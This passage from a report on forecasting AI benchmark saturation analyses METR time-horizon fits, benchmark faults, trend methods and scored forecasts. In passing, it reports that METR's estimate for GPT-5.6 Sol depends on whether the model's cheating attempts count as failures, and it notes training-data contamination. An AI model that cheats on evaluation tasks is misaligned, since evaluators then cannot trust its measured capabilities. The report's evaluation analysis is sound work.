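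METR has since updated its task suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite. Connecting the new results to the old trend will require models that METR has measured on both versions.

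### How few tasks decide an estimate

In December 2025, the blog post *How to game the METR plot* complained that people were basing investment decisions and research priorities on very little data. The time horizons of the best models rose from about one hour to about four that year, and METR's suite had just 14 tasks in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% time horizon at 59 minutes. The post attributes this to the model failing all six tasks of two to four hours. Most of those were hacking contests, and the author suspected that Anthropic had avoided training the model on them for safety reasons. The task topics were also public, so a company could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to.

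A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the exponential trend does not depend on the type of curve METR fits. The employee tried a different type and got much the same growth. METR (2026) then published a fuller answer from a main author of the original time horizon study, who accepted a large part of the complaint. This author had "no idea" whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and wrote that the shortage of tasks longer than two hours was becoming a problem. But the study mainly aimed to estimate the slope of the long-run trend. Its tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so fairly large errors in timing them would barely change the doubling time.

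That is a good defense of the long-run trend, but it doesn't show how fast progress has been recently, and a developer who needs an upper limit for one new model still depends on the few tasks near the edge of that model's ability. METR's January suite had 31 tasks that should take people eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. In a later analysis, METR found that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 16 hours might take four. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that if METR systematically over- or underestimates the length of its long tasks, it could misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

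Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the people whose completion times were used to measure task length are a very small and biased sample. METR agrees that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. If they were faster by the same factor on every task, using their times would shorten every time horizon and models would reach a 40-hour threshold later, but the doubling time would stay the same.

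### How long benchmarks stay useful

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines 60 text-based benchmarks. The paper counts a benchmark as saturated only if the top models score near the ceiling and are statistically indistinguishable. If the top models are indistinguishable but still far from the ceiling, it calls the benchmark stagnated, since a better kind of model could make the test informative again. Reaching human level does not count as saturation, because scores above that level can still separate models.

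Their index uses the scores of the best model (s₁) and the fifth best (s₅):

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap between the two scores. S is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to SE, and close to 0 when it is large relative to SE. Akhtar and colleagues classify an S of 0.7 or above as high saturation.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks (48%) were highly saturated. That share depends on a judgement about how noisy the scores are. To keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating, the index treats a test with n questions as if it had √n. If the top models score 90% and 86% on 400 questions, the index is 0.86, which counts as high, but using all 400 questions in the formula would give 0.05, which counts as low. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions, the ranking of benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18% remained in the same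 category. The index also uses the best model's score as the ceiling, so a benchmark can count as saturated when all the top models are stuck at 30%, and some of the 29 may only have stagnated in this way.

Several popular ways of prolonging a benchmark's life made no clear difference:

- Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, although there were only four of them.
- Open-ended questions did no better than multiple choice.
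- Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Larger benchmarks were also less saturated, though partly because the index depends on standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows. Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks, at 55% of those over five years old and 43% of those under two. This difference was not statistically significant by itself, but age and size were the most consistent predictors when all the factors were considered together.

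The study looked at each benchmark at only one point in time, so it cannot show how long a new one will last before models saturate it. Some recent hard tests have lasted little more than a year. When FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

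ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely, lost most of its difficulty for AI models in about six months. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported a best score of 0.50% at the March 2026 launch. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% by 3 September with its standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that used features designed by OpenAI. The benchmark could therefore still measure substantial improvement only with the standard scaffold.

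METR's enlarged suite had an even shorter useful life at the top end. METR released it on 29 January 2026 and described it as "now nearly saturated" in its progress report for February (METR 2026). These are all examples of tests with short useful lives, and others last longer. But a new test will often fail to supply several years of comparable scores.

### Faulty questions and later corrections

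The two FrontierMath scores come from slightly different versions of the test. Tier 4 had 50 problems in July 2025 and 43 after Epoch AI revised it in June 2026. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems across all FrontierMath tiers. If the seven missing problems were impossible to answer correctly, even a perfect model could have scored at most 86% on the original set. A forecast that models would reach 90% on that set could then have been wrong no matter how capable models became.

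OpenAI found a similar fault in SWE-bench Verified, which Anthropic used for one of its checkpoints. In February 2026, it audited 138 problems that models often failed, out of the benchmark's 500. At least 59.4% of those audited, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer could score only about 84%, not far above Opus 4.6's 81%.

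Faults like these make a model look weaker than it is, which is dangerous in a rule-out test. On Anthropic's 45 harder problems from the benchmark, Opus 4.6 missed the cut-off by 1.26 problems, so two faulty ones could have decided the result. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises scores. The two errors may not cancel out. Akhtar and colleagues found documented faults of some kind in 40 of their 60 benchmarks.

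Mistakes in the analysis can change past scores even when the test stays the same. Until March 2026, METR's software penalised steep success curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Because a strong model succeeds on most of the suite, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which gives the model a longer time horizon. Fixing the mistake reduced the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones.

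A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling. If time horizons double every four months, it delays when models reach any given horizon by about 1.3 months, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. But METR's intervals cover only the choice of tasks and the variation between attempts, so they did not account for an error that affected all recent models in the same direction. Anyone checking a forecast made in February 2026 has to decide whether to score it against the values METR had published by then or the corrected ones.

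## How forecasts are computed from past results

Most methods convert past results to a scale on which progress forms a roughly straight line, extend that line to a future date, and convert the result back into a score or a time horizon. Without the conversion, a straight line would eventually predict benchmark scores above 100%, and it would soon fall far behind time horizons because they grow so fast.

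### The trend in time horizons

METR marks each attempt at a task as a pass or a fail, and typically lets a model try each task eight times. It then fits a curve for each model that gives the probability of success on a task that takes a skilled human t minutes:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability along an S-shaped curve. When a task's length equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so 16 similar tasks count as much as four unrelated ones.

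The same two numbers give the time horizon for any success rate p:

Horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour if β is 1, but only 15 minutes if β is 0.5. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. With that slope, the curve predicts a one-in-three chance that Opus 4.6 completes a 40-hour task, although METR's suite has no task that long.

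METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping. It randomly samples task families from its data, then tasks and attempts, and refits the curve to each resulting sample. The spread of the results gives the interval.

The shape of the curve is an assumption, and it matters most for the strongest models. The sigmoid implies that a strong model almost never fails a very short task. Real models sometimes do, which makes the fitted curve shallower and lengthens the 50% horizon. When METR refitted the curve for Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. Other reasonable curves reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. METR also tested how well each type of curve predicted results on task families left out of the fit, and a simpler version with the same slope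 for every model did best.

The second step is to fit a line through the time horizons of the models that led the field when they came out:

log₂ h = a + b × release date

The doubling time is 1/b. With its January 2026 suite, METR found a doubling time of 196.5 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. Over a year, time horizons would grow 3.6-fold at the slowest of these rates and 17-fold at the fastest, so a forecaster has to decide which period best predicts future growth. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, but it comes from resampling tasks and attempts, so it does not allow for a change in the growth rate.

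A straight line on this scale means exponential growth. METR found that exponential growth fitted the results for models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than linear growth or hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also considered a logistic trend, which starts exponentially and then levels off, but had seen no sign of slowing. Without data from the slowdown, small changes in the early points can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. METR's trend therefore has no ceiling because nobody can yet estimate one, which isn't evidence that no ceiling exists.

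To forecast when models will reach a threshold T, the forecaster counts the doublings that remain:

Days left = doubling time × log₂(T / h)

The starting value of h can matter as much as the doubling time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated 11.3 hours if cheating attempts count as failures and 71 hours if they are left out. The estimates differ by 2.65 doublings, which would move a forecast that starts from this model by almost eight months at 89 days per doubling, and by 17 months at 196.5 days. Starting from the fitted line instead of the latest model makes a forecast less sensitive to a single result, but the line will be too low if progress has sped up.

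### Fitting a benchmark score directly

Most benchmarks have no human completion times, so a forecaster has only the scores. The simplest method relates the score y to one input x, either the release date or the logarithm of training compute:

y = σ(a × x + b)

Suppose the best score on a test was 20% two years ago and 50% one year ago. A straight line gives 80% today and an impossible 110% next year. The sigmoid also gives 80% today, but 94% next year, because progress slows as the score approaches the maximum.

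Pimpale and colleagues fit this curve only to frontier models. A model is on the frontier if no earlier model scored higher or, when the input is compute instead of release date, if no model with less compute scored higher. This keeps weaker models from pulling the curve down, but leaves few data points.

The method is least reliable when a benchmark is new and almost every model fails it. If the best score on a 100-question test rises from 1% to 2% in six months, the sigmoid predicts that models will reach 50% almost three years later. One more correct answer, which would make the second score 3%, shortens that wait by more than a year, to about 19 months.

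The forecaster also has to assume a minimum and a maximum score. Random guessing gets 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and faulty questions can keep even a perfect model below 100%. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR, a score of 1 matches the human experts, and models can score higher. Pimpale and colleagues set the maximum at 1.67, the average of the best scores the benchmark's designers thought achievable. A different maximum would produce a different forecast from the same past scores.

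Training compute has the advantage of being a direct cause of progress, but the raw total can overstate a model's capability. Developers often train a small model on more data than would be most efficient, because a small model is cheaper to run. Pimpale and colleagues correct for this by calculating the least compute that should produce an equally good model. Their figure still excludes training after the main run and the compute a model uses while answering. For most closed models, only the developer knows the total. Release dates are public, and they reflect better algorithms as well as greater compute. A forecast from dates assumes that the combined rate of improvement from both will stay the same.

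### Adding a general measure of capability

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used this pattern to forecast results on difficult tests from results on easier ones. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families (series of models of different sizes from the same developer) on common tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted averages of the scores that best account for the differences between models. The first average, PC-1, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the top three together for about 97%.

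Ruan and colleagues then assume two relationships, which in simplified notation are:

S = θ × log(compute) + ν

σ⁻¹(E) = w · S + v

S is a model's short list of general capability scores, and E is its error rate on the test to be forecast. The function σ⁻¹ undoes the sigmoid. Each family has its own θ and ν because some developers get more capability from the same compute. Since w and v are the same for every family, a forecaster can combine many families in one fit, whereas an ordinary scaling law is often fitted to three to five models from one family. Within each family, PC-1 rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

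Neither equation contains a date. To predict a new model's result on an expensive test, the forecaster first needs the model's scores on cheaper tests. With this method, a developer can learn shortly before a release that a rule-out test is about to fail, but not a year ahead, which is how much notice it may need to build safeguards.

Pimpale and colleagues add the date by making the forecast in two steps:

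z = c × x + d

y = σ(e × z + f)

The forecasting method first predicts a general capability measure, z, from the release date or compute, and then predicts the benchmark score from z. The first step uses only frontier models. The second uses all models, on the assumption that strong and weak models follow the same curve.

The two steps combine into one equation, y = σ(e × c × x + e × d + f). This is a sigmoid in x, as in the direct method, so any gain in accuracy must come from the extra data. If only three frontier models have been tested on a benchmark but 30 have a general capability score, the forecaster can use the 30 to estimate the pace of progress and all the models tested on the benchmark to estimate how capability relates to the benchmark score.

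Pimpale and colleagues tried two capability measures, PC-1 and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two models and choose the one they prefer. Elo ratings are available for almost all frontier models and don't saturate, whereas PC-1 stops being informative once models have saturated all its benchmarks. But an Elo rating measures a model only relative to the other models on the site, so a forecast that a model will reach 1,400 points means 1,400 relative to the models there today.

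### A backtest of six methods

Combining two inputs with three options for the intermediate measure (PC-1, Elo or none) gives six methods. Pimpale and colleagues compared them in a backtest on 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which covers models that anyone can download. They used six benchmarks, which test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction-following.

They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and then to the first three to predict the fourth. The table gives the root-mean-square error for frontier models. This is a kind of average that gives large errors extra weight. An error of 0.082 is 8.2 percentage points.

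| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Of the six methods, going from date to PC-1 to benchmark score worked best, and using Elo instead of PC-1 was close behind. Adding an intermediate step did not always help, since going from compute to Elo to benchmark score worked worst.

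Release date predicted scores less accurately than PC-1, with an error of 0.146 against 0.068, in a separate comparison that included all the models and used each measure to predict scores in a single step. A likely reason is that developers release weak models alongside strong ones, so release date is a poor predictor of a randomly chosen model's score. It is a better predictor for the best model available at the time, which is the one that matters for a rule-out test.

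The ranking of the methods is less certain than it looks in the table. Each group contained few frontier models, and Pimpale and colleagues skipped any group that had none. With six methods compared on so little data, the best one probably won partly by luck. Some test periods also lasted only two months, which is a larger problem for developers. They can't infer much about the error over a year from an error of eight points over two months, because a small mistake in the growth rate has much longer to add up over a year.

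### From chat models to agents

Pimpale and colleagues used the backtest to choose a method for forecasting the performance of agents, which are models that use tools and work through many steps. They predicted Elo from release date and then benchmark score from Elo, because some frontier models lacked the benchmark results that PC-1 requires. They then applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench. The backtest included none of these benchmarks, and its error rates may not apply to them for several reasons.

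In a long task, small gains in the reliability of each step can greatly raise the success rate. If an agent has to get 20 independent steps right, it succeeds 36% of the time when each step is 95% reliable and 82% of the time when each is 99% reliable. On a test with one answer per question, the same improvement would add four percentage points. Real agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes, so the 20-step example exaggerates the effect. A forecaster can still fit a sigmoid to agents' scores, but has to estimate its slope from those scores.

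Agents' scores also depend heavily on their scaffolds. For SWE-bench Verified, Pimpale and colleagues forecast that models would reach 90% around March 2026 with the best public scaffolds, but not until January 2028 with their own simple scaffold. Even a perfect forecast of general capability would not remove this gap of almost two years.

Most of the data also came from a period when developers improved models mainly by enlarging the main training run. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, was a new kind of model, trained to reason at length before answering. Pimpale and colleagues warned that this change could make their forecasts too conservative. People who compare answers on a chat site may also barely notice improvements that help a model finish a four-hour programming task.

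However, the link between simple tests and agent tasks can hold for a model much stronger than those used to estimate it. Ruan and colleagues fitted their equations only to models weaker than GPT-3.5, then predicted GPT-4's performance on two sets of agent tasks from ordinary benchmark scores. But they found that programming ability was particularly important for agents, which a forecaster who uses only PC-1 or Elo may miss. GPT-4 also came out before the shift to reasoning models, so this result doesn't show that the link still held after that shift.

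The forecasts for agents were much less certain than an eight-point error would suggest. Pimpale and colleagues had RE-Bench scores for only eight frontier models. Their best guess was that models would match the human experts around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

### One scale for many benchmarks

PC-1 requires scores on the same set of benchmarks for nearly every model. That is a problem over long periods, because old models fail every question on the new tests and new models get nearly everything right on the old ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solve this by estimating the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together. Epoch AI uses their method, with rescaled numbers, for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The core equation is:

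Score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took tests in common with each of them.

Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The scores alone don't determine the scale, because adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would give the same predicted scores, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. They therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

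Dates play no part in the fit, yet the capability of the best models rose in a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval: 0.45 to 0.67). Ho and colleagues also related the scale to METR's time horizons:

Time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The formula gives time horizons of 3.8 minutes for GPT-4 and about three hours for GPT-5. METR's January estimates were 3.5 minutes and just over three and a half hours. The agreement is encouraging, but it isn't an independent check, because Ho and colleagues derived the formula from METR's earlier estimates. With an increase of 0.55 units a year, the formula implies that time horizons double about every four months.

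Summarizing each model with one number is a strong simplification. For example, Claude models did better than the equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on programming. If a developer concentrated on biology or hacking, its models could likewise pass a dangerous-capability test earlier than their general scores suggest.

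Ho and colleagues think the method also tends to overestimate the difficulty of new benchmarks. When almost every model scores near zero, it cannot easily distinguish a hard test from an extremely hard one. Anyone using these estimates to predict how long a new rule-out test will last would probably expect it to last too long.

### An example with a 40-hour threshold

All these methods forecast a model's capability or score. To forecast when a test will stop ruling out dangerous performance, a developer has to forecast the upper limit. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, or 2,400 minutes.

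Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. In January, METR estimated its time horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The number of doublings left before the upper limit reached the threshold was:

log₂(2,400 / 729) = 1.72

If upper limits grow as fast as time horizons, the forecaster only has to multiply the 1.72 doublings by the doubling time and add the result to the release date. On METR's old suite, the upper limit for the same model was 1,268 minutes, which leaves only 0.92 doublings.

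| Upper limit for Opus 4.5 | Doubling time | Upper limit reaches 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 729 min (new suite) | 89 days (since 2024) | late April 2026 |
| 729 min (new suite) | 131 days (since 2023) | early July 2026 |
| 729 min (new suite) | 196.5 days (since 2019) | late October 2026 |
| 1,268 min (old suite) | 109 days (since 2024) | early March 2026 |
| 1,268 min (old suite) | 196 days (since 2019) | late May 2026 |

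All five forecast dates were too late. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 73 days after Opus 4.5. Its upper limit was already well past the threshold, at 66 hours according to Lee.

Faster progress explains only part of the forecast's error. At 89 days per doubling, the estimate should have risen from 5.3 hours to about 9.5 hours in that time, but it rose to 12. The interval also became much wider. Its upper limit was 2.3 times the estimate for Opus 4.5 and 5.5 times the estimate for Opus 4.6. If that ratio had stayed at 2.3, the upper limit for Opus 4.6 would have been about 27 hours, and the test would still have ruled out the threshold.

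The two upper limits are not perfectly comparable, because the 729-minute limit predates METR's March 2026 correction and the 66-hour limit came after it. If the correction cut the upper limit for Opus 4.5 by 20%, the forecasts from the new suite would move about one to two months later and be further off.

A better forecast would calculate the upper limit by multiplying the estimate by a ratio that grows as models approach the end of the suite. The forecaster could estimate that ratio without future models. They could take METR's list of tasks, simulate the passes and failures of a hypothetical model with a time horizon of, say, 10 hours, and calculate the interval as METR does. Repeating this for 12, 15 and 20 hours would show roughly where the upper limit passes 40 hours. The result would still depend on the assumed curve, but the simulation would have revealed the main problem in advance,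 which is that METR's suite has no task as long as 40 hours, so an upper limit there comes entirely from extending the curve.

The date when the estimate itself reaches 40 hours is a separate forecast. Going from 320 minutes to 40 hours takes 2.91 doublings, which gives early August 2026 if each doubling takes 89 days and mid-June 2027 if each takes 196.5 days. The scale of Ho and colleagues gives a date in between. Their formula converts 40 hours to a capability of 3.35, which is 0.70 above GPT-5. At 0.55 units a year, models would reach that level about 15 months after GPT-5's release in August 2025, in November 2026. Considering only the uncertainty in the growth rate, their interval gives a range from late August 2026 to late February 2027.

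*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks on METR's November 2026 suite that take a person about a working week. This timing is much closer to the faster forecasts than to June 2027, though the change of suite prevents an exact comparison. The test stopped ruling out the threshold when Opus 4.6 was released. If the reported figure is right, the estimate itself was near the threshold by Astra's release in September, so the developer in this example had about seven months between the two releases.

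### A forecast for all benchmarks

In early 2026, a METR researcher made a much broader forecast in a post written in a personal capacity. The researcher thought it likely that, if AI progress continued at its current rate, by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities in frontier models. The researcher wrote the post quickly and gave no calculation or probability, so the forecast is an informed judgement rather than the result of any method described above.

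METR's trend can still serve as a rough check. If time horizons doubled every 196.5 days from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, they would reach about 72 hours by the end of June 2027. If they doubled every 89 days, they would reach about 650 hours, or 16 working weeks. To set an upper limit on models with such horizons, a benchmark from 2026 would need many tasks that take people weeks or months. The researcher expected few such benchmarks to exist, because they are expensive and slow to build.

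The forecast assumes that progress continues at the rate of early 2026, but progress at Anthropic may have been faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Part of that speedup came before the researcher's forecast, so the "current rate" may already include some of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check much of METR's reasoning.

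The forecast also assumes that new benchmarks from 2026 will fail in the same way as old ones. METR's November update gives some reason to doubt this. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tests like these could stay hard for longer than programming tasks, partly because developers can't easily train models on work that no program can grade.

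A test can rule out a dangerous capability only if a model with that capability would pass it. If a model can't design a useful evaluation, that is some evidence that it can't take over AI research, but almost no evidence about whether it could help someone make a pathogen or break into a power company. Read literally, the forecast would be wrong if one old benchmark could still rule out one dangerous capability in mid-2027, but a developer with several thresholds would need at least one such benchmark for each.

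## How registered forecasts compared with later models

Nobody can score the forecast for mid-2027 yet. But forecasters have also registered narrower predictions about particular tests, and many of those predictions can now be compared with results.

The largest set comes from AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe a survey in which they asked people to predict the best score any AI system would reach on each of five benchmarks by the end of 2025. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. For each benchmark, respondents saw a description of the test and the best AI score so far. They could skip any question and could add an 80% interval to their answers. After filtering the data, the organisers had 421 respondents. (Other questions covered AI companies' revenue, public concern about AI and OpenAI's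 risk levels.)

Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, reports that most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group already expected fast progress.

The table compares the survey's median answers with four other sets of forecasts:

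- The "trend fit" is the two-step method of Pimpale and colleagues, who published forecasts for January 2026 in February 2025.
- *AI 2027* is a scenario of rapid AI progress that a forecasting group published in April 2025. The group later checked its own predictions in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).
- The "expert panel" is a regular survey of AI specialists. Its programming forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, and its time horizon forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).
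- Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published her forecasts for 2026 on 14 January on her blog, Planned Obsolescence.

| Forecaster | Test and target date | Forecast | Result | Forecast minus result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend fit | SWE-bench Verified, January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% | +6.1 points |
| Trend fit | Cybench, January 2026 | 66% | 82% | −16 points |
| Trend fit | RE-Bench, January 2026 | 0.73 | 1.13 | −0.40 |
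| Survey | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points |
| Survey | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
| Survey | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| Survey | OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points |
| Survey | FrontierMath (original set), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points |
| *AI 2027* | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | +10.5 points |
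| Expert panel | LiveCodeBench Pro Hard (programming), 2026 | 14% | at least 33% | −19 points or more |
| Cotra | Longest 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 h | about 12 h by February | open |
| Expert panel | Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 h | 3 h 6 min by May | open |

### Problems with the comparison

The results for the trend fit are the survey's figures for the end of 2025. Pimpale and colleagues based the SWE-bench and Cybench forecasts in the table on the best public scaffolds, so it is reasonable to compare them with the best reported scores. Their RE-Bench forecast is harder to judge. They warned that 0.73 might be too low because METR had put little effort into elicitation on that benchmark. The result of 1.13 also comes from a single model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on only five of the seven tasks, so part of the gap may come from differences in testing.

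Pimpale and colleagues also forecast low-elicitation scores of 54% on SWE-bench Verified and 55% on Cybench. Checking these forecasts would require running later models with the same simple scaffold.

The Cybench result is for Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of the 39 tasks that Anthropic had reimplemented from the benchmark's 40. With so few tasks, the standard error is about six points, but that is still too small to explain a miss of 16 or 20 points.

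Epoch AI first recorded the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast error. The benchmark's maintainers had also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks rely on live web pages. By the end of the year, the test was therefore different from the one respondents had been forecasting.

Part of the error in the SWE-bench Verified forecasts came from the starting score. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of 71.7%. Binksmith and colleagues did not count this score because o3 had five attempts at each problem. The best single-attempt score was 55% when the survey opened and rose to 62% that December. Anyone who extrapolated from 72% started about ten points too high, and *AI 2027* also started from 72%.

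Faulty problems may also have held scores down. OpenAI's audit implies that, at worst, the highest possible score is 84%. The true ceiling must be somewhat higher, because the models Epoch AI had run had collectively solved 87% of the problems. Still, for a forecast of 88% to come true, one model had to solve more problems than all of those models had solved collectively.

### The direction of the errors

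Whether a forecast was too high or too low depended heavily on the benchmark. All three forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high, and both forecasts for Cybench were too low.

Epoch AI read respondents' few dozen written explanations and suggested two reasons for the Cybench miss. Some respondents thought the benchmark was hard and did not extrapolate from its past scores. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test because such scores would invite scrutiny.

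The organisers also gave respondents an outdated baseline. They reported the best score as 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. If respondents had added the same 27 points to the correct baseline, their median would have been 72%, and their error would have been half as large. The outdated baseline can't be the whole explanation, because the trend fit was also 16 points too low. If few people had tried hard to elicit good performance on Cybench, as Pimpale and colleagues suspected, later testers may have gained points just by trying harder.

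The expert panel's programming forecast proved too low much sooner. In late 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

One reader objected that the score came from a set of only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems, while GPT-5.2 solved five. The small set is a good reason not to read too much into the jump, but luck probably doesn't explain all of it, because a model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of 15 problems only about one time in 20.

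In a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

*AI 2027* is the main exception. The AI Futures Project estimates that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. A simple average of the individual predictions gives 75%, but almost half of them concern computing power. Progress on the 80% time horizon ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central projection from the group's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the line the group put on its graph. That line contained an error, but 0.66 is the fairer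 score for the published forecast because readers saw the graph.

Cotra's forecasts have erred in both directions. She came third in the AI Digest survey, but her forecasts for 2025 were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. Her time horizon forecast for 2026 soon looked too low. Adjusting every forecast by the same fixed amount would not have corrected the errors in both years.

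### Lead time and new information

Errors should grow with lead time, but too few results have been published to show how quickly. *AI 2027* was off by 10.5 points on SWE-bench Verified after a few months, while the survey was off by 7.1 points after about a year.

The trend fit allows a slightly better comparison. Pimpale and colleagues' chosen method had a root-mean-square error of 9.5 points in the backtest, which used short test periods. Its error was 12 points for the forecasts of SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, which were made almost a year ahead. Including RE-Bench, with its score expressed as a share of the assumed maximum of 1.67, raises the error to 17 points. However, this increase is based on three results from benchmarks that weren't in the backtest.

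Forecast errors measured in percentage points can also hide large errors in dates. Pimpale and colleagues predicted that Cybench scores would reach 66% in January 2026 and 90% in December. A sigmoid through those two points reaches 82% in about July, but Opus 4.5 had already reached that score when Anthropic released it in November 2025, so the predicted date was about seven months too late. By the same rough calculation, the RE-Bench forecast was almost a year and a half too late and the SWE-bench forecast was two or three months too early. A developer who used these forecasts to schedule new tests would have had plenty of time to replace SWE-bench but far too little to replace Cybench or RE-Bench.

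Pimpale and colleagues' 95% interval for when models would match the experts on RE-Bench began in August 2025 and spanned almost eight years. The best score passed the expert baseline by the end of 2025, which was surprisingly early but still within the interval. However, such a wide interval does little to help a developer decide when to build a replacement test.

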